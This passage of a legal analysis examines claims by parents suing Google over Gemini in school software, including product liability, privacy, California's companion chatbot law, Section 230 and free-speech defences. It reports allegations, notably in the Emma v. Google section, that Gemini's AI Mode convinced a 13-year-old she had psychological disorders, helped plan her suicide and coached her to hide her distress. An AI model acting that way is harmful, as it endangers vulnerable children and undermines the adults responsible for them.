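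The product liability claim also depends on the kind of injury. A child who harmed themselves after talking to Gemini has a personal injury. Owen, the invented pupil whose writing has become worse, may have standing, but product liability does not usually cover that sort of injury. The same problem affects the parents' broader claim, quoted by Stanciuc, that Google is "catalyzing mass cognitive decline".

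Courts have generally refused to treat poor learning as an injury when pupils sue schools. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a young man who had finished high school reading at about a fifth-grade level sued for negligence. A California appeals court rejected the claim because educators disagree about how to teach and pupils fail for many reasons outside a school's control. Google can similarly argue that pupils fail for many reasons outside its control. The parents can reply that they are asking a judge to decide only whether a company's software damaged a child's skills, not to define good teaching.

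Claims for purely emotional harm are also difficult. Since *Boyles v. Kerr* (1993), Texas has not recognised a general duty to avoid negligently causing emotional distress. A child who became anxious or withdrawn but had no physical injury would need another basis for the claim.

Other families have avoided part of this problem by also asking for money. The Texas families' *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), filed against Character.AI and Google in Marshall, sought both damages and an injunction and demanded a jury. If the judge had refused the injunction, the families could still have pursued compensation, an option the parents suing over Gemini do not have. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports that the father of Jonathan Gavalas, an adult who died by suicide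 after long conversations with Gemini, is also seeking damages from Google for faulty design and negligence.

### Emma v. Google

A case about one schoolgirl fits these claims much better. On 4 November 2026, four weeks before the Texas suit, the EdTech Law Center and another firm sued Google in Santa Clara County Superior Court, a California state court, on behalf of a 13-year-old they call Emma. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), Google's AI Mode appeared in an ordinary search on her school-issued Chromebook, and she began using it heavily in December 2025. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it.

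Emma's parents allege that the chatbot convinced her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. Her father intervened in time. Like the Texas parents, she sues for design defect, failure to warn and negligence. She also sues for fraudulent concealment, infliction of emotional distress and breach of California's companion chatbot law.

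Emma's lawyers can link a specific feature to one child over a few months. Google can argue that something else caused her crisis, but it can hardly deny that she was injured. Her case also avoids the dispute over personal jurisdiction because Google is at home in California, and it doesn't have to meet federal standing rules because it is in state court.

Alerts from another company's monitoring software could help the Texas parents with their design claim. The software was badly configured and was still sending alerts to a former counsellor at Emma's school nine months after the counsellor had left. But it detected that a child was in danger, and the counsellor warned Emma's family. That suggests Google could have built a similar alert into its school accounts. The family also alleges that Google lets ordinary users see full records of their AI conversations but withholds such records for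 student accounts. A setting that gave schools or parents access would be another possible alternative design, though it would reduce pupils' privacy.

Emma is not one of the 11 children in Texas, so they cannot rely on her injury in place of their own. Her experience could still help show that the product is dangerous and that Google knew of the danger by November. A win for her would not necessarily change what other pupils see, but a large award could give Google a reason to change its products without a judge having to redesign them.

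### Which state's law governs

There is no general federal law of product liability, so a federal judge applies state law, choosing which state's law under the rules of the state where the court sits. Texas courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. In an injury case, they usually start with the law of the place where the injury happened. They then consider where the defendant acted, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship is centred.

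For these families, the child's home, school and alleged injury are probably all in one state, so that state's law should normally govern. The states judge designs differently:

| Child's state | How its courts judge a design |
|---|---|
| Texas | Risks against usefulness, with proof of a safer alternative design |
| New York | Risks against usefulness, with proof that a safer design was feasible |
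| Georgia | Risks against usefulness, with alternative designs as an important factor |
| California | Either an ordinary consumer's expectations or risks against benefits |
| Pennsylvania and Illinois | Consumer expectations, risks against usefulness, or both |
| Oklahoma | Whether the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect |
| Indiana | Whether the maker used reasonable care in the design |

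California's law is among the most favourable to the parents. Its consumer expectations test would not require them to propose another design. The Raines are using this test against OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under California's other test, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Indiana's law is much less favourable because its product liability statute excludes transactions that are mainly for a service, and Google will probably describe Search and Classroom as services.

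The parents may therefore ask the judge to apply California law to everyone, because Google made its main decisions there. Pistol owners from across the country made a similar argument in *Spence v. Glock* (2000). They said their guns had a design defect and wanted Georgia law to govern all their claims, because Glock's American company was based in Georgia. The trial judge agreed, but the Fifth Circuit reversed, finding that the judge had not properly considered the interests of the owners' own states. The differences between state laws will matter again when the parents ask to represent a nationwide class.

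Emma's family could face the same question in California. They appear to be the North Carolina family mentioned in news reports on the Texas suit, and North Carolina does not allow strict liability in product cases. If North Carolina law applied, Emma would have to rely on negligence and her other claims.

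## The privacy, consumer protection and chatbot law claims

The parents also bring three state-law claims that may avoid some of the problems with product liability, because they don't require proof that Gemini is a defective product. The parents accuse Google of invading pupils' privacy, breaking California's companion chatbot law and violating the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Each claim covers only part of what they object to. The chatbot claim probably helps only the California family, and the parents limit the deceptive trade practices claim to Texas pupils.

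The three unidentified counts might resemble claims in cases over similar products, such as Emma's claims for fraudulent concealment and infliction of emotional distress. Families suing over school data also often add wiretap claims, as in the Illinois case against the Chicago Board of Education and the software company PowerSchool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Student Advances PowerSchool Suit Over Data Collection* (2025).

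### Invasion of privacy

This claim is most likely one for intrusion upon seclusion. In Texas, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant intentionally intruded on their private affairs, physically or otherwise, in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The Texas Supreme Court first recognised a right to sue for invasion of privacy in *Billings v. Atkinson* (1973), a case about a tapped telephone line. California also has a constitutional right to privacy that people can enforce against private companies. New York has no general claim of this kind, only a statute against using someone's name or likeness commercially without permission. The New York family would therefore probably lose this count if New York law applied.

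Tech Justice Law lists privacy among the harms to children, but early accounts of the suit don't specify what data the parents say Google takes. According to Government Technology, the families in *Schwarz v. Google* say the company's records include whom pupils communicate with and what they create. They also say some of the resulting products "purport to analyze and predict student performance and behavior". Conversations with Gemini could be even more sensitive, because a child may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't put in an essay.

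Google can reply that a pupil who types a message to Gemini is sending it to Google, so receiving the message isn't an intrusion. The parents would then need to show that Google used the messages in a way families didn't expect, such as to develop a commercial product.

Judges have disagreed about similar claims against other education companies. In March 2025 Judge James Donato of the federal court in San Francisco found it plausible that PowerSchool had tracked pupils without their parents' knowledge, even after they left its website, according to Local News Matters. He let five claims proceed, including the intrusion claim, and dismissed three others, according to Captain Compliance's *The PowerSchool Privacy Lawsuit*. But in February 2026 another California federal judge dismissed a suit against Renaissance Learning. Bloomberg Government's *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection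 of Student Data* (2026) reports that the judge found the plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded intrusion, wiretapping, negligence or consumer protection claims. The Texas parents will therefore need to identify the data Google took from a particular child and what it did with that data.

Even if the parents won this count, the most natural remedy would be an order for Google to stop collecting or using certain data, and children could still use Gemini to do their homework.

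### Whether a school can consent for parents

Google's main defence will probably be consent, because people generally can't sue over an intrusion they agreed to. In *Schwarz*, Google relied on schools' consent, an argument that draws on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA requires companies to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, but under FTC guidance, a school can consent in a parent's place if the company uses the information only for an educational purpose the school has authorised.

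New Mexico's attorney general sued Google in February 2020 over its use of school consent, accusing the company of using its education software to spy on pupils for commercial purposes. According to MediaPost's *Google Defeats New Mexico AG's Lawsuit Over Student's Privacy*, Google replied that schools, unlike Google, know who each pupil's parents are and are in regular contact with them. The law firm Hunton reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in September 2020.

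The judge, Nancy Freudenthal, went further than the FTC's guidance. In a passage quoted by the law firm ZwillGen, she wrote that it "seems persuasive" that schools can also consent when a company collects information for other commercial purposes. The precedent helps Google, but it comes from a trial judge, and the two sides in that case settled in 2021 before an appeals court could review it.

The FTC has since taken a stricter position. In 2023 it obtained an order against Edmodo, an online classroom company that had collected children's data without parental consent and used it for advertising. The agency also accused Edmodo of unlawfully outsourcing its COPPA duties to schools. In 2025 the FTC updated its COPPA rules but decided not to add school consent to them, so companies can still rely only on guidance.

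School consent under COPPA also covers only the collection of data. In the IXL Learning case, Judge Rita Lin refused to treat it as consent to arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ed Tech Data Harvesting Lawsuit Can Move Forward, Judge Says* (2024). By similar reasoning, a school that lets Google collect a child's data hasn't necessarily agreed, on the parents' behalf, to let a chatbot advise the child about self-harm. COPPA doesn't apply to pupils aged 13 or over, so for them the judge in the Gemini case would have to decide under state law whether a school could give up a pupil's privacy.

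The judge may not be able to decide the question of consent before discovery. In June 2026, a federal judge in Oakland let Chrome users pursue an invasion of privacy claim because Google had not shown at that early stage that they had consented (Mealey's, *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google*, 2026). Google's agreements with the children's schools will matter, as will anything the schools sent home for parents to sign.

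### Why the parents can't sue under federal privacy law

Congress left enforcement of COPPA to the FTC and state attorneys general, so parents cannot sue under it. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to the FTC and New York to settle allegations that YouTube had illegally collected children's data. Parents and advocacy groups can ask the FTC to act but can't force it to. In May 2025 the advocacy groups EPIC (2025) and Fairplay urged the agency to investigate Google for opening Gemini to young children. Julie Liddell, founder of the EdTech Law Center, told K-12 Dive that her firm had turned to lawsuits as "a last resort" after getting too little from lawmakers and federal agencies.

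Parents can't enforce the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) in court either. It gives them rights over their children's school records, but it regulates schools that receive federal money, not the companies that supply them. The Education Department can withhold that money if a school breaks the rules. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a student could not use Section 1983 to sue his university over a breach of FERPA. The law also lets schools share records with some contractors without parents' permission, as long as the school keeps direct control over how the contractor uses them.

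The parents therefore have to rely on state privacy law, and COPPA may block some of those claims because it bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with its own rules. In *Jones v. Google*, children sued under the laws of six states, saying YouTube had tracked them online without their parents' consent. Google relied on that clause, and Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the case. She reasoned that private suits over conduct COPPA regulates would bypass the FTC's role in enforcing it, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

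The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision, holding that COPPA does not block state-law claims over conduct that COPPA also forbids (EPIC, 2023). The FTC (2023) then filed a brief supporting the ruling. Courthouse News reports that Judge P. Casey Pitts followed the same approach in a later case, letting children sue Google under state privacy and consumer laws for allowing app developers to track them.

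*Jones* doesn't bind a judge in Marshall, and Google has an argument even if the judge follows it. If COPPA accepts a school's consent, a state-law claim that Google also needed the parents' consent would require more than COPPA does, and Google could argue that the claim is therefore inconsistent with COPPA. The parents would then have to show that Google used the data for something the school could not approve.

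The Illinois family faces an extra risk if they rely on their state's biometric privacy law, which covers data such as faceprints and voiceprints. In 2022 a federal judge held that COPPA displaced a claim against Google under that law, but said Google might have broken a separate Illinois law on student data, according to IAPP's *Google may still face penalties after BIPA violation claims dismissed* (2022). That ruling came before *Jones*. COPPA should matter much less to the design and negligence counts, because it regulates data collection, not what a chatbot tells a child.

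### California's companion chatbot law

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and begins at section 22601 of the state's Business and Professions Code. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, technical help, internal research, or productivity and analysis related to source information. It also excludes some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

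Google can say that it designed Gemini as an assistant and not as a friend. But the definition depends on what the system can do, so a general-purpose chatbot could qualify even if its maker never advertised it as a companion. The school products differ a good deal:

| Product | Is it a companion chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Gemini app | Probably, since pupils can discuss almost anything with it |
| AI Mode | Possibly, because it can hold long conversations, though Google will call it a search tool |
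| Gemini in Classroom | Less likely, because its ready-made prompts relate to assignments |
| Gemini Notebook | Probably not, because it works from a set of documents |
| AI Overviews | Probably not, because they are short answers above search results |

EdTech Law Center is already applying the law to AI Mode in Emma's case. Her thousands of messages a month are evidence that a child can use AI Mode as a companion. Google could answer that the tool doesn't form a relationship if it remembers nothing between conversations, so the parents need to find out what Gemini stores for pupils' accounts. The exclusion for productivity tools may not help Google much, because it applies only to bots used solely for the listed purposes, and a chatbot that helps with algebra and then discusses a pupil's loneliness has another use.

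This distinction could be a problem for the Berkeley parent, the only plaintiff from California, who has complained about AI-written answers in Search. The claim is weak if the child saw only AI Overviews, but much stronger if the child held conversations in AI Mode.

If the law applies, Google must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI and, during long conversations, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a minor or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. Google would struggle to argue that it doesn't know pupils are minors, because its default setting treats them as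 under 18.

The parents' allegations about disclosure and self-harm safeguards match two of these duties. Google could point to its product labels and any crisis hotline messages Gemini showed. Evidence that Gemini gave a child a harmful answer would help the parents, but a single failure wouldn't prove that Google had no procedure.

Anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for an injunction, damages of at least $1,000 per violation and legal fees. The law suits the parents because it specifically allows injunctions, which are the kind of order they want. However, it covers companies that offer companion chatbots to users in California, so it gives the other seven families no obvious claim.

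An order under this law would mostly require labels, reminders and a better response to children in distress. But the law also forbids companies to let a companion chatbot engage with users without a suicide-prevention procedure. If Google had no adequate procedure, a judge could order it to keep the chatbot away from California pupils until it adopted one. Such an order is the closest this law comes to the parents' main demand.

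### The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act

Only a "consumer" can sue under the main part of this act. It defines a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services "by purchase or lease", and a pupil who signs in to a school account has not bought anything.

Texas courts have sometimes treated people as consumers when someone else paid. In *Kennedy v. Sale* (1985), an employee could sue over group health insurance that his employer had bought. In *Birchfield v. Texarkana Memorial Hospital* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that a premature baby who lost her sight after hospital treatment was a consumer because she had received the care, even though her parents had made the contract. A pupil can similarly argue that the district acquired Google's products for pupils to use.

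But somebody paid in those cases. Google gives schools its basic education suite for free and sells more advanced versions. Texas appeals courts have generally held that people who receive something as a gift are not consumers. The Texas family would have a better claim if their district paid for the version their child uses, or if they focus on the Chromebook, which the district presumably bought. A parent who bought a Chromebook for homework would have an even stronger claim.

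*Amstadt v. U.S. Brass Corp.* (1996) is another obstacle. Homeowners whose plumbing leaked sued the makers of the plumbing system and its parts. The Texas Supreme Court rejected their claims under the act because the companies' alleged deception was not connected with the homeowners' own purchases. Google can argue that it marketed its software to school districts, not to this family. The parents could respond that Google promoted the software specifically for pupils, whereas the plumbing companies had sold general building materials.

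The parents must also identify conduct that the act prohibits. If they claim that Google made misleading statements about safety, they have to show that they relied on those statements, which is difficult for parents who say they didn't know Gemini was there. They may do better to argue that Google acted unconscionably, meaning that it took advantage of people's lack of knowledge to a grossly unfair degree. That argument doesn't require reliance on a particular statement, and it fits their allegation that Google switched Gemini on in August without warning families.

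The act requires consumers to send a company written notice at least 60 days before suing for damages, to give it a chance to settle. The parents didn't need to wait because they want only a court order. If they later added a request for damages, Google could ask the judge to pause the claim until the company had received proper notice.

To obtain an injunction under the act, a consumer must prove that the conduct caused economic loss or mental anguish, even if the consumer gives up damages. The Texas family could use evidence that they paid for tutoring because of Gemini, for example. Ordinary worry about a child's use of AI would not be enough for mental anguish. A judge who finds the claim groundless must order the plaintiffs to pay Google's reasonable legal fees.

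If the family wins, the most natural remedy would be a court order telling Google to stop the deception. Google could comply by telling parents clearly which AI features their children have and what the risks are. To get Gemini removed from schools, the family would have to persuade the judge that disclosure could not fix the unfairness.

### The monopoly allegations

The parents' lawyers say that Google made Search "virtually irreplaceable through antitrust violations", in Tech Justice Law's words, but none of the seven identified counts is an antitrust claim. If the parents brought one, it would probably be for tying, which means making customers take one product in order to get another. They would say that Google requires schools to accept its AI if they want Search. To show that this is automatically illegal, they would have to prove four things:

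- Search and the AI features are separate products
- schools can't get Search without the AI
- Google has market power in search
- the condition affects a substantial amount of business in the market for AI products

Courts usually decide whether products are separate by asking whether customers want one without the other. Los Angeles Unified's decision to keep Search while disabling the AI summaries is good evidence that some do. Google would answer that AI is part of a modern search engine. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to treat Microsoft's bundling of its web browser with Windows as automatically illegal, and said a judge must weigh the bundling's benefits against its harm to competition. A judge who took the same approach here would have to consider whether AI makes Search better for pupils.

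The parents' injuries are a more basic problem for an antitrust claim. A private plaintiff must show harm from reduced competition, even when seeking only an injunction. If Gemini makes a child dependent on AI, an equally bad chatbot from a tiny company would cause the same harm. A competing tutoring business that lost school customers would have a more conventional antitrust injury. This may be why the parents' lawyers describe Google's market power but, as far as press reports show, are not suing over it.

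The parents could use an earlier ruling against Google as evidence of its market power in search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising, mainly by paying companies such as Apple to make Google the default search engine. The parents could perhaps also ask a judge to stop Google from disputing its market power in search again.

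Mehta did not decide that Google has a monopoly in Chromebooks or classroom software, or that it illegally tied AI to Search. The evidence at his trial predates AI Mode and the November policy. Google appealed in January 2026, so a judge is less likely to treat the findings as settled.

In his remedies decision of September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He barred exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He also barred Google from requiring device manufacturers to carry the Gemini app if they want its other apps. That restriction resembles what the parents want for schools, but it covers how Google gets its products onto devices, not whether a school can turn off AI Overviews. The parents can't enforce Mehta's order because they weren't parties to that case.

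Mehta also found that AI chatbots had begun to compete with traditional search engines. Google could use this finding to argue that schools now have more alternatives than they did when the government sued it in 2020. If the parents' lawyers add a tying claim, they would do better to find a school district willing to join the suit, because Google imposes the condition on schools, not families.

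## Section 230 and free speech as defences

Google has not yet filed a defence, but it could raise two that technology companies often use when sued over content on their services. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from claims over information that other people supply. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Either could defeat a claim even if the parents proved that Gemini had harmed a child, and the parents cannot avoid either defence by giving up damages.

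Both defences work better against complaints about what Gemini wrote than against complaints about how Google built it into school software.

### The Section 230 test

Under the law's main provision, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Judges usually divide this into three conditions, and a company has to meet all of them:

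- it provides or uses an interactive computer service
- the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information
- somebody else provided that information

Google easily meets the first condition, because Search and Gemini both run online. The third condition is the hardest for Google to meet. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a single sentence can have more than one provider. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

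### Who provides a sentence written by Gemini?

Section 230 clearly covers ordinary search results, which consist of a link and a short preview copied from someone else's page. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man found that Google's preview of a legal database showed his name next to the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Google because Google had not written any of those words, but the parents are not suing over links.

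A chatbot reply is different, because Gemini composes new text. Google could argue that Gemini learned from other people's writing and that the pupil's question prompted the answer. That might work if a pupil pasted in a paragraph and asked Gemini to repeat it. It is hard to argue that a child who mentions trouble at home has provided a reply advising them to run away. Elizabeth Nolan Brown argues in Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI?* that the user's part in producing an answer will sometimes make liability unclear. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said it will not be a defence for content that ChatGPT creates. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, take the same view of AI-generated content.

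An AI Overview falls in between, since it summarises web pages that other people wrote. Google can cite *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), in which locksmiths complained that Google Maps showed fake competitors. Google had turned the fake businesses' addresses into map pins, and a federal appeals court in Washington held that the pins were still other people's information in a new form. A court took a stricter view of LiveRamp, a data company that compiled information about people into files for sale. Goldman (2026) reports in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that the court treated LiveRamp as a provider of those files, although he criticises part of its reasoning.

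The Munich Regional Court temporarily barred Google from repeating an AI Overview's false claims that two publishers were involved in scams. According to Techdirt, the court treated the overview as Google's own content, partly because the AI had drawn connections that none of the linked pages contained. The ruling has no authority in Texas, and German law does not include Section 230, but an American judge could make the same distinction. An overview that closely follows one page looks like a longer preview, while one that combines several pages or adds a claim found in none of them looks like Google's own writing. The parents would need to show which kind their children saw.

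American courts have only begun to apply Section 230 to generative AI. In August 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), still described its application to AI summaries as a new question. In the clearest ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March, the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss claims under Section 230 over advertisements that Meta's AI tools had helped to produce, because the AI-made content could plausibly be Meta's own creation. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, warn that platforms may lose the law's protection for such advertising if other courts agree. The same court had let a platform keep its protection in *Ryan v. X* (2024), but that platform had used AI to moderate posts, not to write them.

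Google's conduct suggests that it may not rely heavily on this defence. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a conservative activist is suing for defamation, saying that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that anyone else received the statements, that Google acted with the required bad faith, or that he suffered damages. Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments in July. Google did not raise Section 230 in that motion, though it may still do so later in the case. The omission is odd if Google thinks the law covers chatbot replies, because companies value Section 230 mainly as a way to end a case early.

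### Claims about switches and defaults

Even if other people provided the information, as may be true of some AI Overviews, Section 230 applies only if the claim treats Google as the publisher of that information. The Fifth Circuit's two main rulings on this point reached different results.

In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a 13-year-old Texas girl joined the social network by saying she was 18. A man contacted her through it and later sexually assaulted her. Her mother sued MySpace for negligence, arguing that it should have verified ages and kept adults away from children. The Fifth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim because it in effect sought to hold MySpace responsible for the messages between the girl and the man.

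*A.B. v. Salesforce* (2024) is more helpful to the parents. Victims of sex trafficking sued Salesforce for supplying customer management software to Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution. The Fifth Circuit let the claims proceed, although Salesforce argued that they depended on what Backpage had published. The court asked whether the duty Salesforce had allegedly broken came from acting as a publisher or required it to do a publisher's work, such as reviewing or removing posts. It concluded that a duty not to profit knowingly from a trafficking business did neither.

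Google would not have to review any web pages to give administrators an off switch, leave Gemini off by default or ask for a parent's consent. Under *Salesforce*, claims that it should have taken such steps probably don't treat it as a publisher. Google will reply that *MySpace* also concerned missing safety features. But another user harmed the girl in *MySpace*, whereas the parents say that Google's own software harmed their children. The Fifth Circuit's judges are also divided over *MySpace*. In 2023 they voted 8–7 against reconsidering its approach in a case about Snapchat.

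Pleading a design defect does not always avoid Section 230. In October 2025 a Delaware judge dismissed claims against Snap, Apple and Verizon by a family whose daughter had received messages from a predator. The family had pleaded negligence, failure to warn and design defect, but the judge found that every claim was based on the companies' failure to block those messages, as Goldman reports in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*. Meta is making a similar argument against the *K.G.M.* verdict, saying the young woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Google can't easily say that about a child who depends on Gemini, since there is no other person in the conversation.

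The Third Circuit has limited Section 230 in another way. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover it. Other appeals courts, including the Second Circuit in a case over Hamas posts on Facebook, had held that Section 230 did cover recommendations. The Third Circuit also said that TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos if the girl had found the video by searching. That remark helps Google defend its list of links, but it may help less with AI Overviews, which appear whether or not the pupil asked for a summary.

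Other courts have since narrowed Section 230 too. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state pursue Meta over Instagram's design. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) describes the ruling as severely limiting the law in that state. In August the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that this removes the law's chief benefit, early dismissal. If the parents' case moved to California and Google lost its Section 230 argument at the start, Google would probably have to go through discovery before it could appeal.

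### Is Gemini's output protected speech?

The First Amendment applies even though the parents are private citizens, because a judge who orders a company to stop speaking is using the government's power. Google could argue that Gemini's answers are its own expression, since its employees chose the training material and decided how the model should respond. It could also rely on its users' right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

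If Google claimed Gemini's answers as its own expression, it would damage its Section 230 defence, because it would be saying that it provided the answers. Google could avoid most of that conflict by relying on pupils' right to receive the answers.

Character Technologies and Google tried the free speech argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over a teenager's suicide. Judge Anne Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at the motion-to-dismiss stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies had compared the output with video games and other media that the First Amendment protects, and Conway asked what made it similar. Brittain (2025) reports in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* that she said the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together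 by an LLM" are speech. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind both Character.AI and Gemini.

Conway left the question open, and the case settled before she could reconsider it with evidence. Her doubt is also easy to criticise. A pupil who reads Gemini's explanation of the French Revolution receives ideas in words, as they would from a textbook. A government ban on chatbots that criticised the president would also plainly raise a free speech problem.

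Conway drew on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own rules. Google can argue that writing an answer is at least as expressive as arranging posts. However, the majority did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to what users do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that if a company leaves moderation decisions to an AI tool, the results may not reflect any person's choice.

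To answer Barrett's point, Google could submit its guidelines for Gemini and testimony from the people who shaped Gemini's answers for under-18s. That evidence would strengthen Google's claim to be a speaker, but it would also help the parents show that Google was responsible for the answers their children received.

If a judge treats Gemini's output as speech, Google has a strong precedent in the Fifth Circuit. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), a 14-year-old boy died after trying a dangerous act described in an article. The court threw out a jury award to his family, holding that the First Amendment protected the article because it did not amount to incitement. Few of Gemini's answers would lose protection under that standard. The parents could reply that Hustler printed the same words for every reader, while Gemini responds to what one child has just told it. A court could reasonably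 treat such a response as more like personal advice than publishing, though the Fifth Circuit has not said so.

### Would removing Gemini restrain speech?

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance. Google would argue that removing Gemini is a sweeping prior restraint because it would block harmless explanations of algebra along with harmful conversations about suicide, while the parents would describe the removal as withdrawing a defective product.

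Two Supreme Court decisions help the parents. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York closed an adult bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Court found no First Amendment problem because the state was not targeting the books. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed the law affected speech, but applied a less demanding test because the government was trying to stop China from collecting Americans' data, not to suppress any message.

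Under both decisions, much depends on why the judge makes the order. The order has little to do with content if the reason is that Google collects children's data or turned Gemini on without telling anyone, but it targets content if the reason is that Gemini's responses tell children to break with their parents. The claim that pupils lose practice in thinking is harder to classify. The harm would be the same whichever correct answer Gemini gave, which suggests that the order wouldn't target content. But the harm comes from reading answers instead of working them out, and the government can't normally ban a book of answers for that reason.

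Pupils' own right to receive information may be weaker in Texas than elsewhere. In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the full Fifth Circuit held that library users could not invoke that right to challenge a public library's removal of books. By similar reasoning, a pupil has no right to make a school provide Gemini. But *Llano* concerned a public body's choice about its own collection, whereas a court order would also stop schools that want Gemini from having it.

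### The parents' requests compared

Section 230 is a minor threat to all the requests that Faisal reports, except where they reach AI Overviews that closely follow other people's pages. The First Amendment risk varies much more:

| Request | First Amendment risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Gemini from the education products | High | It stops all of Gemini's answers, including harmless ones |
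| Require verifiable parental consent | Moderate | Children could not receive the answers until a parent agreed |
| Stop making Search depend on accepting AI | Low to moderate | Google may say that it has a right to decide how to present its results |
| Provide an off switch for AI in Search | Low | Schools decide what to show, and Google can still offer AI |
| Keep Gemini off by default | Low | Schools can turn it on |

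The Supreme Court rejected something similar to a parental consent rule in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale of violent video games to children but let parents buy the games for them. The Court struck the law down and doubted that the state could keep children from hearing something merely because their parents had not agreed first. A consent rule for the whole class would likewise keep Gemini from children whose parents don't mind it but never return a consent form.

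The parents can cite *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), in which the Supreme Court let households order advertisers to stop sending them mail they considered sexually provocative. They can also point out that a rule for school accounts would leave children free to use Gemini at home. *Rowan* supports a right to opt out better than a requirement to opt in, so the parents' request would be easier to defend if Google had to switch Gemini off only when a parent objected.

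Google lost an early round of a similar dispute in August 2026, when Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that requires parental consent before platforms show children addictive feeds. Google, Meta and TikTok had challenged the law and have appealed the ruling. According to Crowell & Moring, Davila reasoned that the feeds reflect users' interests and do not express the platforms' views. That reasoning is less useful against Gemini, which writes its own answers, but the ruling shows that a judge may accept a consent rule when it concerns how a service works.

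Against the requests about Search, Google can cite *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), in which a New York federal judge held that the First Amendment protected a search engine's choice of results. The plaintiffs in that case wanted Baidu to include pro-democracy material it had left out. Letting schools turn off AI Overviews would not make Google add or remove any page from its results, and Google could still show the overviews to every pupil whose school wanted them.

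## The proposed class and whether a court could certify it

The parents filed their suit as a class action, but until a judge certifies a class, the case belongs only to the eight families.

Plaintiffs use a class definition to identify whom they want to represent, usually by place, dates and what the defendant did. Neither the lawyers' announcement nor the news coverage gives the parents' definition, including which states and dates it covers, whom it excludes and whether it has subclasses. Tech Justice Law says only that the suit is for "American students and parents" and for millions of families. Faisal reports that the deceptive trade practices count is for Texas students alone, but that limit applies only to that count.

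A class defined as every pupil with a Google school account would include children whose schools block Gemini. If the class were limited to pupils whom Gemini has harmed, nobody could tell who belonged to it without investigating each child. In *DeBremaecker v. Short* (1970), the Fifth Circuit rejected a class of Texans active in the peace movement because the description was too vague. The parents would do better to define the class by something Google's records show, such as whether a pupil's account had access to Gemini on a given date.

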